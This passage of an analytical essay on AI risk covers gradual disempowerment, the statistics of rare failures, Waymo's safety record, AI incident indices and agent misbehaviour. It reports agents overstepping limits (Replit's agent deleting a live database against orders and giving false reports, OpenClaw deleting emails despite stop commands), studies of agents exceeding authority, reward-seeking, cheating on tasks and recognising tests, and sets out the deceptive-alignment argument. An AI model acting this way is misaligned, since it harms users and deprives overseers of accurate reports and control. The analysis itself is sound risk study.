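Hanson adds that economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still find only modest losses. He suggests that a twelve-year-old monarch who needs someone to run the kingdom isn't obviously worse off with a smarter adviser.

This is a good reason not to assume that smarter agents must be more harmful. However, Hanson also says that agency problems get worse when principals can't see what their agents do and when agents can easily coordinate, and both conditions may apply to AI. Many copies of one AI model may coordinate more easily than human employees, and may act faster than anyone can follow. The usual models of agency also tend to assume that contracts are enforceable, which may stop being true if the agents help run the institutions that enforce them.

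The bigger problem is that people can grow richer without keeping their influence. A regent could make a young monarch rich and never hand over power. Hanson's argument is mainly about whether people will be better off, and it is much weaker on whether they will still be in charge.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for including only feedback that makes the problem worse. In their scenarios, society moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička finds this implausible because people react to the effects they expect from a technology by forming movements, passing laws and refusing to use it. Countries also adopt technologies at different speeds, so some could learn from others' mistakes.

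Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies and governments with something to gain from AI would work against resistance to it, but they don't show that these companies and governments would usually win. Many people would lose their jobs to AI. They would know that they had lost something, and they would still have votes for as long as elections mattered. This makes a smooth loss of control less likely.

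Jedlička instead expects that major social conflict could break out before advanced AI arrives, because people anticipate its arrival. Such resistance could stop a gradual loss of control but still do a lot of damage.

A related criticism is that nobody has spelled out the steps from a world with many capable AI systems to one that people no longer control. AI might help people coordinate, manage complicated institutions and foresee the results of their decisions. A government could use a good forecasting system to predict a policy's effects, and drop the policy if they looked terrible. Inequality could also grow a great deal without humanity as a whole losing control.

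Kulveit and colleagues offer mechanisms, such as the declining importance of wages and taxes on work, but they don't say how large each effect would be or how much of it a society could withstand. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect the loss before they had given up their authority, but it says that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military AI alone. These gaps are a good reason to be uncertain about the argument, though they don't refute it.

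### Whether aligned agents and property rights would be enough

People might keep their influence if agents did what their owners wanted and the law allowed only people to own property. Companies run by AI would still belong to shareholders, who would receive the profits and could replace the agents. Shareholders today often know very little about the companies they own, yet most still get their money. On this view, the likely danger is that a few owners become extremely powerful, which would be bad for most people but would leave some humans in control.

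Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital will not preserve people's power. Property rights depend on the state that enforces them, and an owner who can't understand a business may struggle to direct it. Competition also limits what owners can do. If a shareholder makes a company stop doing something harmful, the company may lose customers to less scrupulous rivals.

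This collective problem would remain even if every agent were perfectly aligned with its owner. If a company wants to avoid a tax on AI profits, its aligned agent will lobby against the tax, and so will the agents of every other such company. Each agent does what its owner asked, but together they weaken the tie between the government and its citizens.

Aligned agents and secure property rights would make it much less likely that all people lose control. But they would offer much less protection to someone who owns nothing and whose work nobody needs. That person would depend on the generosity of owners or the state.

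People also disagree about what control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems, much as airline passengers can choose where to go without flying the plane. It also describes three ways Bales thinks people could lose power to AI: domination, where AI systems actively exercise power over people; incapacitation, where people become less able to get things they want; and disenfranchisement, where AI systems play the key role in determining the future. People who lived well and got whatever they asked for might still be disenfranchised in this sense. Whether that would be a catastrophe depends partly on values, so evidence alone can't settle it.

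### Observations that would count for or against it

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. Increases in these measures would show that delegation was growing, but not that people were losing control, since people can delegate a great deal and still get what they want. Researchers would also have to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, which Kulveit and colleagues list as a priority.

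Failed attempts to reverse delegation would be stronger evidence. For example, a city might vote to return welfare decisions to human officials, then find that nobody could do the job or that the rest of its systems no longer worked without the agents. A single failure could be due to bad planning. If such failures happened repeatedly in different countries, and more often where delegation had gone further, they would support the argument.

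The argument would also be stronger if governments that came to rely on AI profits for revenue paid less attention to voters than similar governments that still relied on taxing wages. It would be stronger, too, if popular taxes or limits on AI repeatedly failed because the companies they targeted had become too influential.

The argument would look weaker if organisations regularly took decisions back from agents at a modest cost, or if countries taxed AI to pay for more generous public services when wages shrank as a share of national income. It would also look weaker if limits on delegation held even when breaking them was profitable.

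The growth in delegation so far is consistent both with a future in which people lose control and with one in which they simply have better tools. The claim that institutions will stop serving people once they no longer need them is hard to test while institutions still depend on people. If control became impossible to regain, the clearest evidence would arrive too late to be of much use.

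## Why a good record says little about rare disasters

As the purchasing example showed, an agent that could cause a rare disaster will usually have the same clean record as one that couldn't. How much a clean record proves can be calculated from its length.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent has the same chance p of failing on every run, and one run doesn't affect the next. The chance that it gets through n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, such a record would be a remarkable piece of luck. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest p that remains is the solution of

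(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is approximately p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small.

This is the rule of three, which *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* credits to Hanley and Hand. The paper gives the example of a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to beds without heart monitors. After six months and 100 patients, nobody has had a cardiac arrest. The risk is evidently low, but by the rule of three it could still be as high as 3%.

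Suppose a company tests an agent 10,000 times and sees no failures. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3 in 10,000. If customers run the agent ten million times a day, the test result is compatible with anything from zero to 3,000 failures a day.

The 3 applies at 95% confidence, and at 99% it becomes 4.6. One failure in 10,000 runs raises the 95% upper bound from 3 in 10,000 to 4.7 in 10,000, so a record with one failure and a record with none support fairly similar conclusions about the agent.

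The purchasing employee stopped checking after 499 good orders. For that record, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 166 on the failure rate. Her estimate was lower, at 1 in 501, because it averages over all the rates that might be true, whereas the bound is a cautious limit. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million orders, the company would need three million orders without a failure, which would take thirty years at 100,000 orders a year. A hundred similar companies could do it in under four months if they pooled their records.

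The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the 10,000 tests are small variations on 100 situations, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests, and the upper bound would be close to 3%. The calculation also assumes that the real decisions resemble the tested ones.

The rule can also be too pessimistic, because it uses only the record. If a new kettle has boiled 100 times without exploding, the rule puts the upper limit on its risk at about 3% per boil. The risk is far lower than that, as we know from engineers' understanding of how kettles fail and from the millions of similar ones that have worked for years. A company can reasonably believe its agent's risk is far below 3/n if it has comparable knowledge about the agent or has made the disaster physically impossible. However, much less is known about today's agents than about kettles.

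### Growth and the first failure

Suppose a failure happens once in 100 million decisions, and its chance never changes. Agents make one million decisions in the first month, and the number doubles every three months. After N decisions in total, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − e^(−N / 100 million),

which reaches 50% when N is about 69 million.

| Month | Decisions that month | Total so far | Chance of at least one failure so far |
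|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 million | 3.8 million | 4% |
| 6 | 3.2 million | 12 million | 11% |
| 9 | 6.3 million | 27 million | 24% |
| 12 | 13 million | 58 million | 44% |
| 13 | 16 million | 74 million | 52% |
| 18 | 51 million | 242 million | 91% |

The chance that a failure has occurred passes 50% late in month 13, when agents are making decisions at about 19 times the rate of the first day. If they had stayed at one million decisions a month, reaching 50% would have taken 69 months. Growth therefore brings the first failure sooner, but by then the company has built much of its work around the agents, whereas a company that never expanded would still be using them for a small job.

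In the twelve months after the 50% point, the agents would make about 1.1 billion more decisions, enough for eleven failures on average. A company that needed a year to scale back would experience most of those failures before it finished.

Growth this fast also limits how well any record can predict future failures. When volume doubles every three months, the next three months bring slightly more decisions than all previous months combined. A clean record of n decisions is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3/n, so however long the record gets, it is still compatible with about three failures in the coming quarter.

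### When the largest losses dominate

The discussion so far has been about whether a failure happens. Failures also differ in size, and a record of many small ones can be a poor guide to the largest.

A common model of heavy-tailed losses is the Pareto distribution. With a minimum loss of 1 and an exponent of 1.2, the chance that an incident costs more than x is

x^(−1.2), for any x of at least 1.

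Half of all incidents then cause a loss below 1.8, while the average loss is 6. On average, one incident in n causes a loss above n^(1/1.2), so this value is a reasonable measure of the typical largest loss among n incidents. For comparison, the last column below uses an exponential distribution with the same average, in which very large losses are much rarer.

| Number of incidents | Typical largest loss, Pareto | Typical largest loss, exponential |
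|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 316 | 41 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 83 |

When the number of incidents grows from a thousand to a million, the largest loss doubles in the exponential case and becomes 316 times as large in the Pareto case. A company could investigate its first thousand incidents carefully and still not know how large the worst loss in the next million would be.

The average loss is also hard to estimate. In the Pareto example, incidents that cost more than 316 account for about a third of the long-run average loss. There is a 37% chance that a thousand incidents include none that large, and the company will then probably underestimate the cost of running its agent.

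The exponent of 1.2 is only an assumption. With an exponent of 3, the typical largest loss would rise from 10 to 100, which is far easier to plan for. Nobody knows the right figure for AI agents. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents have no history of settled insurance claims yet. Real losses also have a ceiling, unlike losses in a Pareto distribution, and a company can lower that ceiling by limiting what an agent can reach.

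Insurers care about the exponent because it determines how much they gain by selling more policies. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, warn that if tails are heavy enough, each new policy adds more catastrophe risk than its premium covers. With an exponent of 1.2, pooling still helps, but slowly. The typical largest loss, divided by the number of incidents, is 0.32 in a pool of a thousand incidents and 0.1 in a pool of a million, so making the pool a thousand times bigger cuts this figure only to about a third. With an exponent below 1, the average loss is infinite and pooling no longer helps.

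### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best-measured case of people handing consequential decisions to a machine. American regulators require companies to report crashes, exposure can easily be measured in miles driven, and there are decades of data on human drivers.

Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The distance is 3 divided by that rate, a shortcut known as the rule of three. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover it.

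That is the minimum, because it assumes a perfect record. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. It would take even longer for safer cars, because there would be fewer deaths to count. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

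Ten years later, the miles exist because Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, released its cars anyway. They had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from a little over 220 million at the end of March (Waymo, 2026). Waymo therefore gathered much of the evidence that its cars are safe enough for the public while they were already carrying passengers.

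Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. There were about 180 injury crashes, compared with over 1,000 expected for human drivers, and three serious ones, compared with 58. With only three, chance matters, and the long-run average for that distance could plausibly be as high as nine, which would still be about 85% below the human figure.

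Waymo had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, a 100% reduction in each city compared with human drivers. How surprising those zeros are depends on the distance driven. Multiplying the miles in each city by the human crash rate there gives the number of serious crashes expected from human drivers over the same distance.

| City | Miles driven | Serious crashes expected from human drivers | Chance that human drivers would also have had none |
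|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67 million | 10 | Under 1 in 10,000 |
| Austin | 21 million | 3.6 | About 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | About 15% |

The Los Angeles record is strong evidence. In Atlanta, ordinary drivers would have had about a one-in-seven chance of a clean record, so the clean record there is weak evidence by itself.

Waymo produced these comparisons, although it publishes the underlying data and used peer-reviewed methods. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is an independent study from IIHS, an American road-safety institute set up by insurers. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and finds that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, than human drivers. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco,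 and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

IIHS researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate reports, discard cases such as crashes on private land, and then judge which of the remaining 736 crashes a reasonable person would have reported, which left 22% of them. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other companies must report their crashes but not their miles. The institute's president says the system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously, and nothing nearly as good exists for AI agents.

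### What the driving record can and can't settle

The record establishes that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on ordinary streets in these cities. It also gives good evidence on serious injuries, at least for all the cities combined.

Waymo's record can't yet show whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would barely be enough to show a difference. Waymo has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, so it includes them in its figures for serious injuries instead of reporting them separately. It has also simulated past fatal crashes from an Arizona suburb, and its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it. These simulations are useful evidence, but of a different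 kind from a record on the road.

The record also can't settle how safely the cars drive on freeways. The comparison with human drivers excludes freeways because Waymo has driven few miles on them. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025. After several incidents in May 2026, regulators restricted the service and Waymo paused freeway trips nationwide. The company made corrections and gradually resumed the trips from late July. On November 5, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco. In a separate incident, another car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

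California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo again stopped freeway rides everywhere (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). The company says there were no collisions and nobody was hurt.

The suspension is consistent with the crash statistics. The cars hit nothing, so these incidents would not have appeared in a count of crashes even if Waymo had included freeways. But a car that drives into a construction zone could kill several workers, and the regulator didn't wait for that to happen. Researchers can estimate the risk of a disaster from near-failures like these, often faster than by counting disasters.

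Another limit is that the cars keep changing. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant updates to Waymo's software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from old miles. Waymo answers such concerns by saying that recent driving makes up a growing share of the total, and that dividing the miles by software version would leave too few in each group. Both points are fair, so a company can have either a long record of several systems or a short record of the current one. Tests before each release can fill some of the gap.

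Reimer also thinks that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. The rule of three gives one reason to agree. A type of failure that has never happened in 271 million miles could still happen as often as once every 90 million. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and if Waymo's software drove all of them, that failure could occur up to 33,000 times a year. The true number may be far lower, but a record that is impressive for one company's taxis would still prove little about a whole country's driving.

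The harm from an ordinary road crash is also limited to the people near it. The harm from an agent with access to a company's files or bank accounts may have no comparable limit, so the agent would need a longer record to support the same confidence about its worst failures.

### Incidents per use of AI

Trout and colleagues tried to build a measure for AI in general that is similar to road deaths per mile. They made one index of incidents and one of usage for 2023 to 2025. Each index is the average of several series, all rescaled so that 2023 equals 1.

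The incident index has four parts:

- incidents involving generative AI in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies mostly on news reports
- OpenAI's disclosures, such as the number of complaints it received under EU law and of reports it made to an American child-protection organisation
- Anthropic's disclosures, including the number of accounts it banned
- lawsuits about generative AI, of which 173 began in those three years.

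The usage index combines the number of ChatGPT and Gemini users, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text that models process, and companies' spending on model access, which gets double weight.

Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting level and the usage index to 19 times, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80%. Trout and colleagues think the models became more reliable and that people learned where the models work well.

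To test this, they recalculated the ratio after leaving out each series in turn, then each pair of series. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions. It rose sharply in the other, which left out both the incident database and the lawsuits and so used only company disclosures. They attribute this rise mostly to missing data for 2023.

These tests show that the result doesn't depend on any one series, but not that the series measure the right thing. Trout and colleagues themselves call the index fragile. It mixes harms that happened, attempts at misuse that companies stopped, and accusations in court. The number of banned accounts mostly reflects how hard a company looks for misuse. News coverage may rise with public interest in AI and fall once failures become routine, and businesses have reasons not to publicize their failures. With only three yearly figures, a statistical test of the trend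 wouldn't mean much.

The usage figures also have a problem. Newer models often produce long chains of reasoning before they answer, so the amount of text they process can grow much faster than the number of questions or decisions. If a model writes ten times as much to reach the same answer, this counts as more usage in the index, and incidents per unit of usage fall even though nothing has become safer.

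The size of the decline depends heavily on the choice of series. Public incidents per dollar of company spending on models fell by 91% in two years. The only comparison within a single company compares OpenAI's moderation actions and reports with the number of ChatGPT messages. Both grew more than fivefold between 2024 and 2025, and the ratio of actions and reports to messages fell by only about 12%. Better detection at OpenAI could explain why the ratio didn't fall further, but the gap between 12% and 91% is a reason to treat the headline figure of 80% as a rough indication that usage is growing faster than known incidents.

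The index's data also come mostly from consumers asking chatbots questions. It has no separate figure for agents that move money or change files, so it doesn't show that agents have become 80% safer.

### Whether the largest losses are growing

In the same report, Trout and colleagues are more pessimistic about severity, saying that the maximum loss from a single incident appears to be rising. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. In 2025, a solar company in Minnesota sued Google, alleging that false claims in its AI search results had cost the company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. By 2026, families had filed a growing number of wrongful-death suits against AI companies.

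This is a short list of prominent cases, and several of the losses are still only allegations. A rise in the number of incidents would also explain the trend more simply than a change in the technology, because the largest of many incidents tends to be larger than the largest of a few. In the Pareto example, a 3.8-fold increase in incidents would roughly triple the typical largest loss, even if each incident were no more likely to be severe.

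Trout and colleagues argue that larger numbers aren't the only cause, because people are using AI for more consequential tasks and models' abilities are improving faster than their reliability. This is plausible, since a chatbot that only answers questions about refunds can't delete anything. But the public cases aren't enough to separate these causes from the effect of larger numbers. That would require recording the cost of every incident above a certain size and checking whether large losses have become a bigger share of the total. The distinction matters less for someone planning how much money to set aside, because the worst loss is likely to grow either way.

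### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was building a product with a coding agent from Replit. According to Tom's Hardware, he had already complained of lies and half-truths from the agent, but at the end of the eighth day he still seemed positive about it and praised its ideas and writing. On the ninth day, he discovered that it had deleted a live company database, although he had told it to make no changes.

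According to NDTV, he also said the agent had been covering up faults with fake data and false reports. The agent then told him he couldn't restore the database. Fortune (2025) reports that this was wrong and that he recovered the data himself. He suspected that the agent either had made up its answer or didn't know about the recovery options.

Eight days without a deletion is very weak evidence about how often deletions happen. By the same calculation as before, it can't rule out a rate of almost one every three days. Lemkin might have learned more from the problems he had already complained about than from the absence of a disaster, because an agent that gives false accounts of small things may also give false accounts of large ones. But he couldn't have predicted from those problems that the agent would delete a database.

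The incident also shows that the same action by an agent can lead to very different losses. Lemkin got his data back, so the damage was limited. If he hadn't been able to restore it, the same command could have ruined a small company. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists the case as one incident, and it would have been one incident either way, so a count of entries doesn't measure how severe the losses were.

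Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said the company was introducing an automatic separation between test and live databases. The company also improved its recovery system and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. An agent without access to the live database can't delete it, however often it makes mistakes, so this kind of fix can make disasters rarer without making the agent more reliable.

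But the fix applied to only one company's product. Xu and colleagues list similar cases from 2025 and 2026 in which coding agents deleted live databases or wiped users' personal folders, sometimes with a single command. Each company can learn from its own disaster, but customers are safer only if other companies learn from it too.

### A falling rate and a falling tail

Incidents per use could fall with almost no decline in risk. The purchasing agent described earlier gets a quantity wrong once in 1,000 orders, which costs $200, and shuts the factory once in a million orders, which costs $5 million. If a new version made 80% fewer quantity errors and was otherwise the same, incidents per order would fall by about 80%, but the expected loss per order would fall by only about 3%, from $5.20 to $5.04.

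| | Old version | New version | New version, if shutdowns also double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents per million orders | 1,001 | 201 | 202 |
| Average loss per order | $5.20 | $5.04 | $10.04 |

The incident rate falls by 80% with the new version, but the average loss falls by only 3%. If the new version also caused twice as many shutdowns, the incident rate would still fall by 80%, but the average loss would nearly double. The company would probably not notice the increase for years, because at 100,000 orders a year it would expect one shutdown every five years. Meanwhile, the employees would see far fewer errors and might reasonably want to give the agent more to do.

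Some improvements reduce both common, minor failures and rare, severe ones, so a better average isn't necessarily misleading. An agent that reads instructions more carefully should order fewer wrong quantities and also fewer wrong valves. Companies also have the strongest reasons to fix their worst failures, as Replit did. But the average rate isn't evidence that severe failures have become rarer, because common, minor incidents make up nearly all of the count.

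Medicine offers more direct evidence. In the 1970s, about one in 10,000 patients died from anaesthesia, and doctors' insurance premiums were rising. As Trout and colleagues describe, insurers and anaesthetists began to collect and study settled claims, and used what they learned to change how anaesthetists worked. By the 1990s, deaths had fallen to about one in 100,000. Death and permanent brain damage also fell from 56% of claims to 32%. This change in the mix of claims shows that severe outcomes declined faster than milder ones, which a fall in the total could not have shown. However, the average payment per claim, another measure of severity, rose over the same period.

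Anaesthetists had several advantages. Deaths are hard to hide, insurers already had the files, and the basic procedure changed slowly enough for one decade's lessons to be useful in the next. Companies that use AI agents often don't have to tell anyone when one fails. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that coding agents can complete is doubling about every four months. By the time anyone had collected enough severe incidents to estimate their rate, the agents that caused them would probably be out of use. Trout and colleagues want governments to make companies disclose severe incidents, and they want insurers to pool their data. To make it possible to estimate a rate, companies would also have to disclose how much they use their agents. Most driverless-car companies still keep their usage figures private.

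## When agents behave differently in new conditions or with more authority

The rule of three assumes that an agent's future work resembles its past work. If the work changes, or the agent acts differently once it has more authority, even a long, accurate record can describe conditions that no longer apply.

### An inbox larger than the test

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence safety lab, spent weeks testing an agent called OpenClaw on what she called her "toy inbox". It suggested which emails to archive or delete, and it worked well. In February 2026 she asked it to do the same for her real inbox, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes a screenshot in which she asks the agent from her phone what it is doing, then tells it three times within three minutes to stop.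 It carried on until she ran to the computer it was working on and shut the agent down.

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long job fills that space, the agent's software makes room by compressing the earlier text, a step called compaction. Yue's real inbox was big enough to trigger this, and she thinks the agent lost her instruction as a result. She isn't sure this is the whole explanation, because the agent's files may also have contained an instruction to "be proactive". In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she says she had deleted every such instruction she could find but may have missed one. The size of the loss is also unclear. Windows Central reports hundreds of deleted emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) mentions only an attempt to delete them. Both rely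 on what Yue wrote.

If she is right about the cause, no amount of practice with the toy inbox could have revealed the problem, because that inbox never triggered compaction. Suppose the manufacturer tests its purchasing agent on 10,000 short jobs and sees no failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate on short jobs is probably below 3 in 10,000. But if 2% of real jobs are long enough to trigger compaction, and the agent then forgets its spending limit on one in ten of those jobs, it will fail on one real job in 500, nearly seven times that bound. Thirty tests on long jobs would have had a 96% chance of exposing the problem.

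It is hard to know beforehand that length matters. Even Yue, who works on AI safety, said the weeks of success had made her overconfident. She had told the agent not to delete anything, but its access to her account still allowed it to. Read-only access would have been a simpler protection, because it would have prevented deletions even after the agent lost the instruction.

### How often agents exceed their authority

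Researchers at Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina measured how often agents go beyond what a user allowed when nothing blocks them from doing so (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*). They started from 44 documented cases of this. For each case, they wrote down the user's instruction, what would count as finishing the job, and which actions would exceed the instruction. They then varied the setting, the stakes and the pressures on the agent to create 286 tasks in ten fields, including finance, healthcare and travel.

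A run counts as a breach if the agent takes any of the listed actions, even if no harm follows. In one task, the user wants to know why some code won't compile and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but also posts the user's sensitive code on the forum without authorisation. The agent could complete every task without a breach. It could also ask a simulated user for permission, and this user refused any proposed breach.

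The researchers ran four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, the software that turns a model into an agent. The agent exceeded its authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort level and harness. A Claude model judged the runs, and its verdict matched a human's in 97 of the 100 runs the researchers checked.

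| Comparison | Breaches in the first group | Breaches in the second | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and high reasoning effort | 19.3% | 19.1% | No |
| Breach would cause direct harm, and would not | 17.9% | 20.8% | No |
| Malicious instructions in the task, and ordinary pressures | 17.6% | 23.5% | Yes |
| Agent asked the user before finishing, and did not | 14.0% | 21.6% | Yes |

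Ordinary pressures led to more breaches than attacks did, so a company that tested its agent only against attackers would miss much of the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in about 14% of runs in two of the three harnesses and 19% in the third, so an unchanged model can behave differently when a company moves it to new software. Agents that asked before acting had fewer breaches, but asking may not be the reason, since agents may ask more often on tasks where the limits are easier to see.

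Zhang and colleagues go too far when they conclude that someone who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them. Every task was based on a case where an agent had already overstepped, and everyday work presumably offers fewer occasions for it. But the count leaves out any breach that wasn't on the list. The tasks also had a five-minute deadline, which rules out the long jobs that caused trouble for Yue.

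The study also doesn't vary how much authority the agent has, so it shows that agents exceed limits but not whether they do so more often when the limits are wider. Researchers could test this by running the same purchasing task with spending limits of $2,000 and $500,000 and comparing how often agents exceed them. Breaches would do more damage at the higher limit even if they were equally frequent, but it would be more worrying if they also became more frequent.

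### Why a misaligned agent might behave well at first

A dishonest bookkeeper has good reason to keep perfect accounts until someone gives her access to the main bank account. Some researchers worry that an AI agent could behave in the same way, like the influence-seeking systems in Christiano's account. Their argument has four premises:

- The agent pursues something other than what its developers and users want.
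- It can tell, at least roughly, when people are testing or watching it.
- It behaves well at those times because good behaviour serves its own aim.
- More authority gives it more to gain from behaving badly, or makes it harder for people to stop it.

If all four are true, the harm comes when the agent has the most authority, which people gave it because of its good record. More data of the same kind would not help, because even a million supervised decisions are little evidence of what the agent would do unsupervised. In the extreme case, which researchers call deceptive alignment, a model behaves perfectly whenever people evaluate it and very differently afterwards.

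### Training that favours the grader

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model could learn to do what its developers want or to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which it has learned.

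In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, while the other copy learned the reverse. If each copy then writes in the style it was taught the grader prefers, the model is following the grader. The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and on short programming tasks it identified the right party each time.

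They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. In another test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
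|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Before it saw any documents, the late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time, so the documents mostly worked by making it more honest when it thought the grader wanted honesty. This is better than lying regardless, but its honesty depended on what it believed someone would reward. Højmark and colleagues argue that such a model may behave unpredictably when there is no grader or the grader can be fooled. Auto-approve could create that situation, although they didn't test it.

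These results support the premise that a model can pursue something its developers didn't intend. They come from research versions of one model that had no safety training, so they don't show how strongly commercial models favour the grader. The method also can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, and only the second would have a reason to wait for more authority.

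### Models that recognise tests

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Partly for this reason, Højmark and colleagues avoided prompts that describe what the grader wants. They show a transcript in which GPT-5.5 identifies such a prompt as a test and chooses the answer it thinks the testers want. They picked their transcripts by hand, so the example doesn't show how often this happens.

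A model may also take grading into account without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic study that used a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, the monitor found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case in which a Claude Mythos model, after obtaining answers it wasn't supposed to see, considered how its result would look to anyone who checked.

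A model can recognise a test without behaving worse outside it, just as an honest student knows when she is sitting an exam. To support the argument, researchers have to show that the model's behaviour depends on whether it believes it is being watched. Pistillo and colleagues conclude from several studies that models increasingly adjust their behaviour when they recognise an evaluation. If that is right, a good test result becomes weaker evidence as models improve, just when companies want to use it to justify giving models more authority.

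### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published figures on how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

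The cheating test in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models. The table gives some of the results, including three that appear in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
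| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The range is partly good news, because it shows that building capable agents doesn't inevitably lead to heavy cheating. Some of the strongest models cheat least, and rates among Google's models differ almost eightfold. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all of them had tried to cheat. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports rates from 7.8% to 14.1%. These are lower bounds, because the automated monitor may have missed some cheating. The institute similarly said that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, not just on how capable it is.

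How often a model misbehaves on one test is a poor guide to how often it will misbehave on another. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in most of Gray Swan's runs, but in the study by Zhang and colleagues no model exceeded its authority in more than 24% of runs overall. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest breach rate in that study, yet METR detected more cheating from it than from any other public model METR had evaluated in the same setup. Different definitions of cheating explain some of this, but a company can't assume that a model with a low rate on one test will behave well in its purchasing department. The rate could also be low partly because the model recognised the test.

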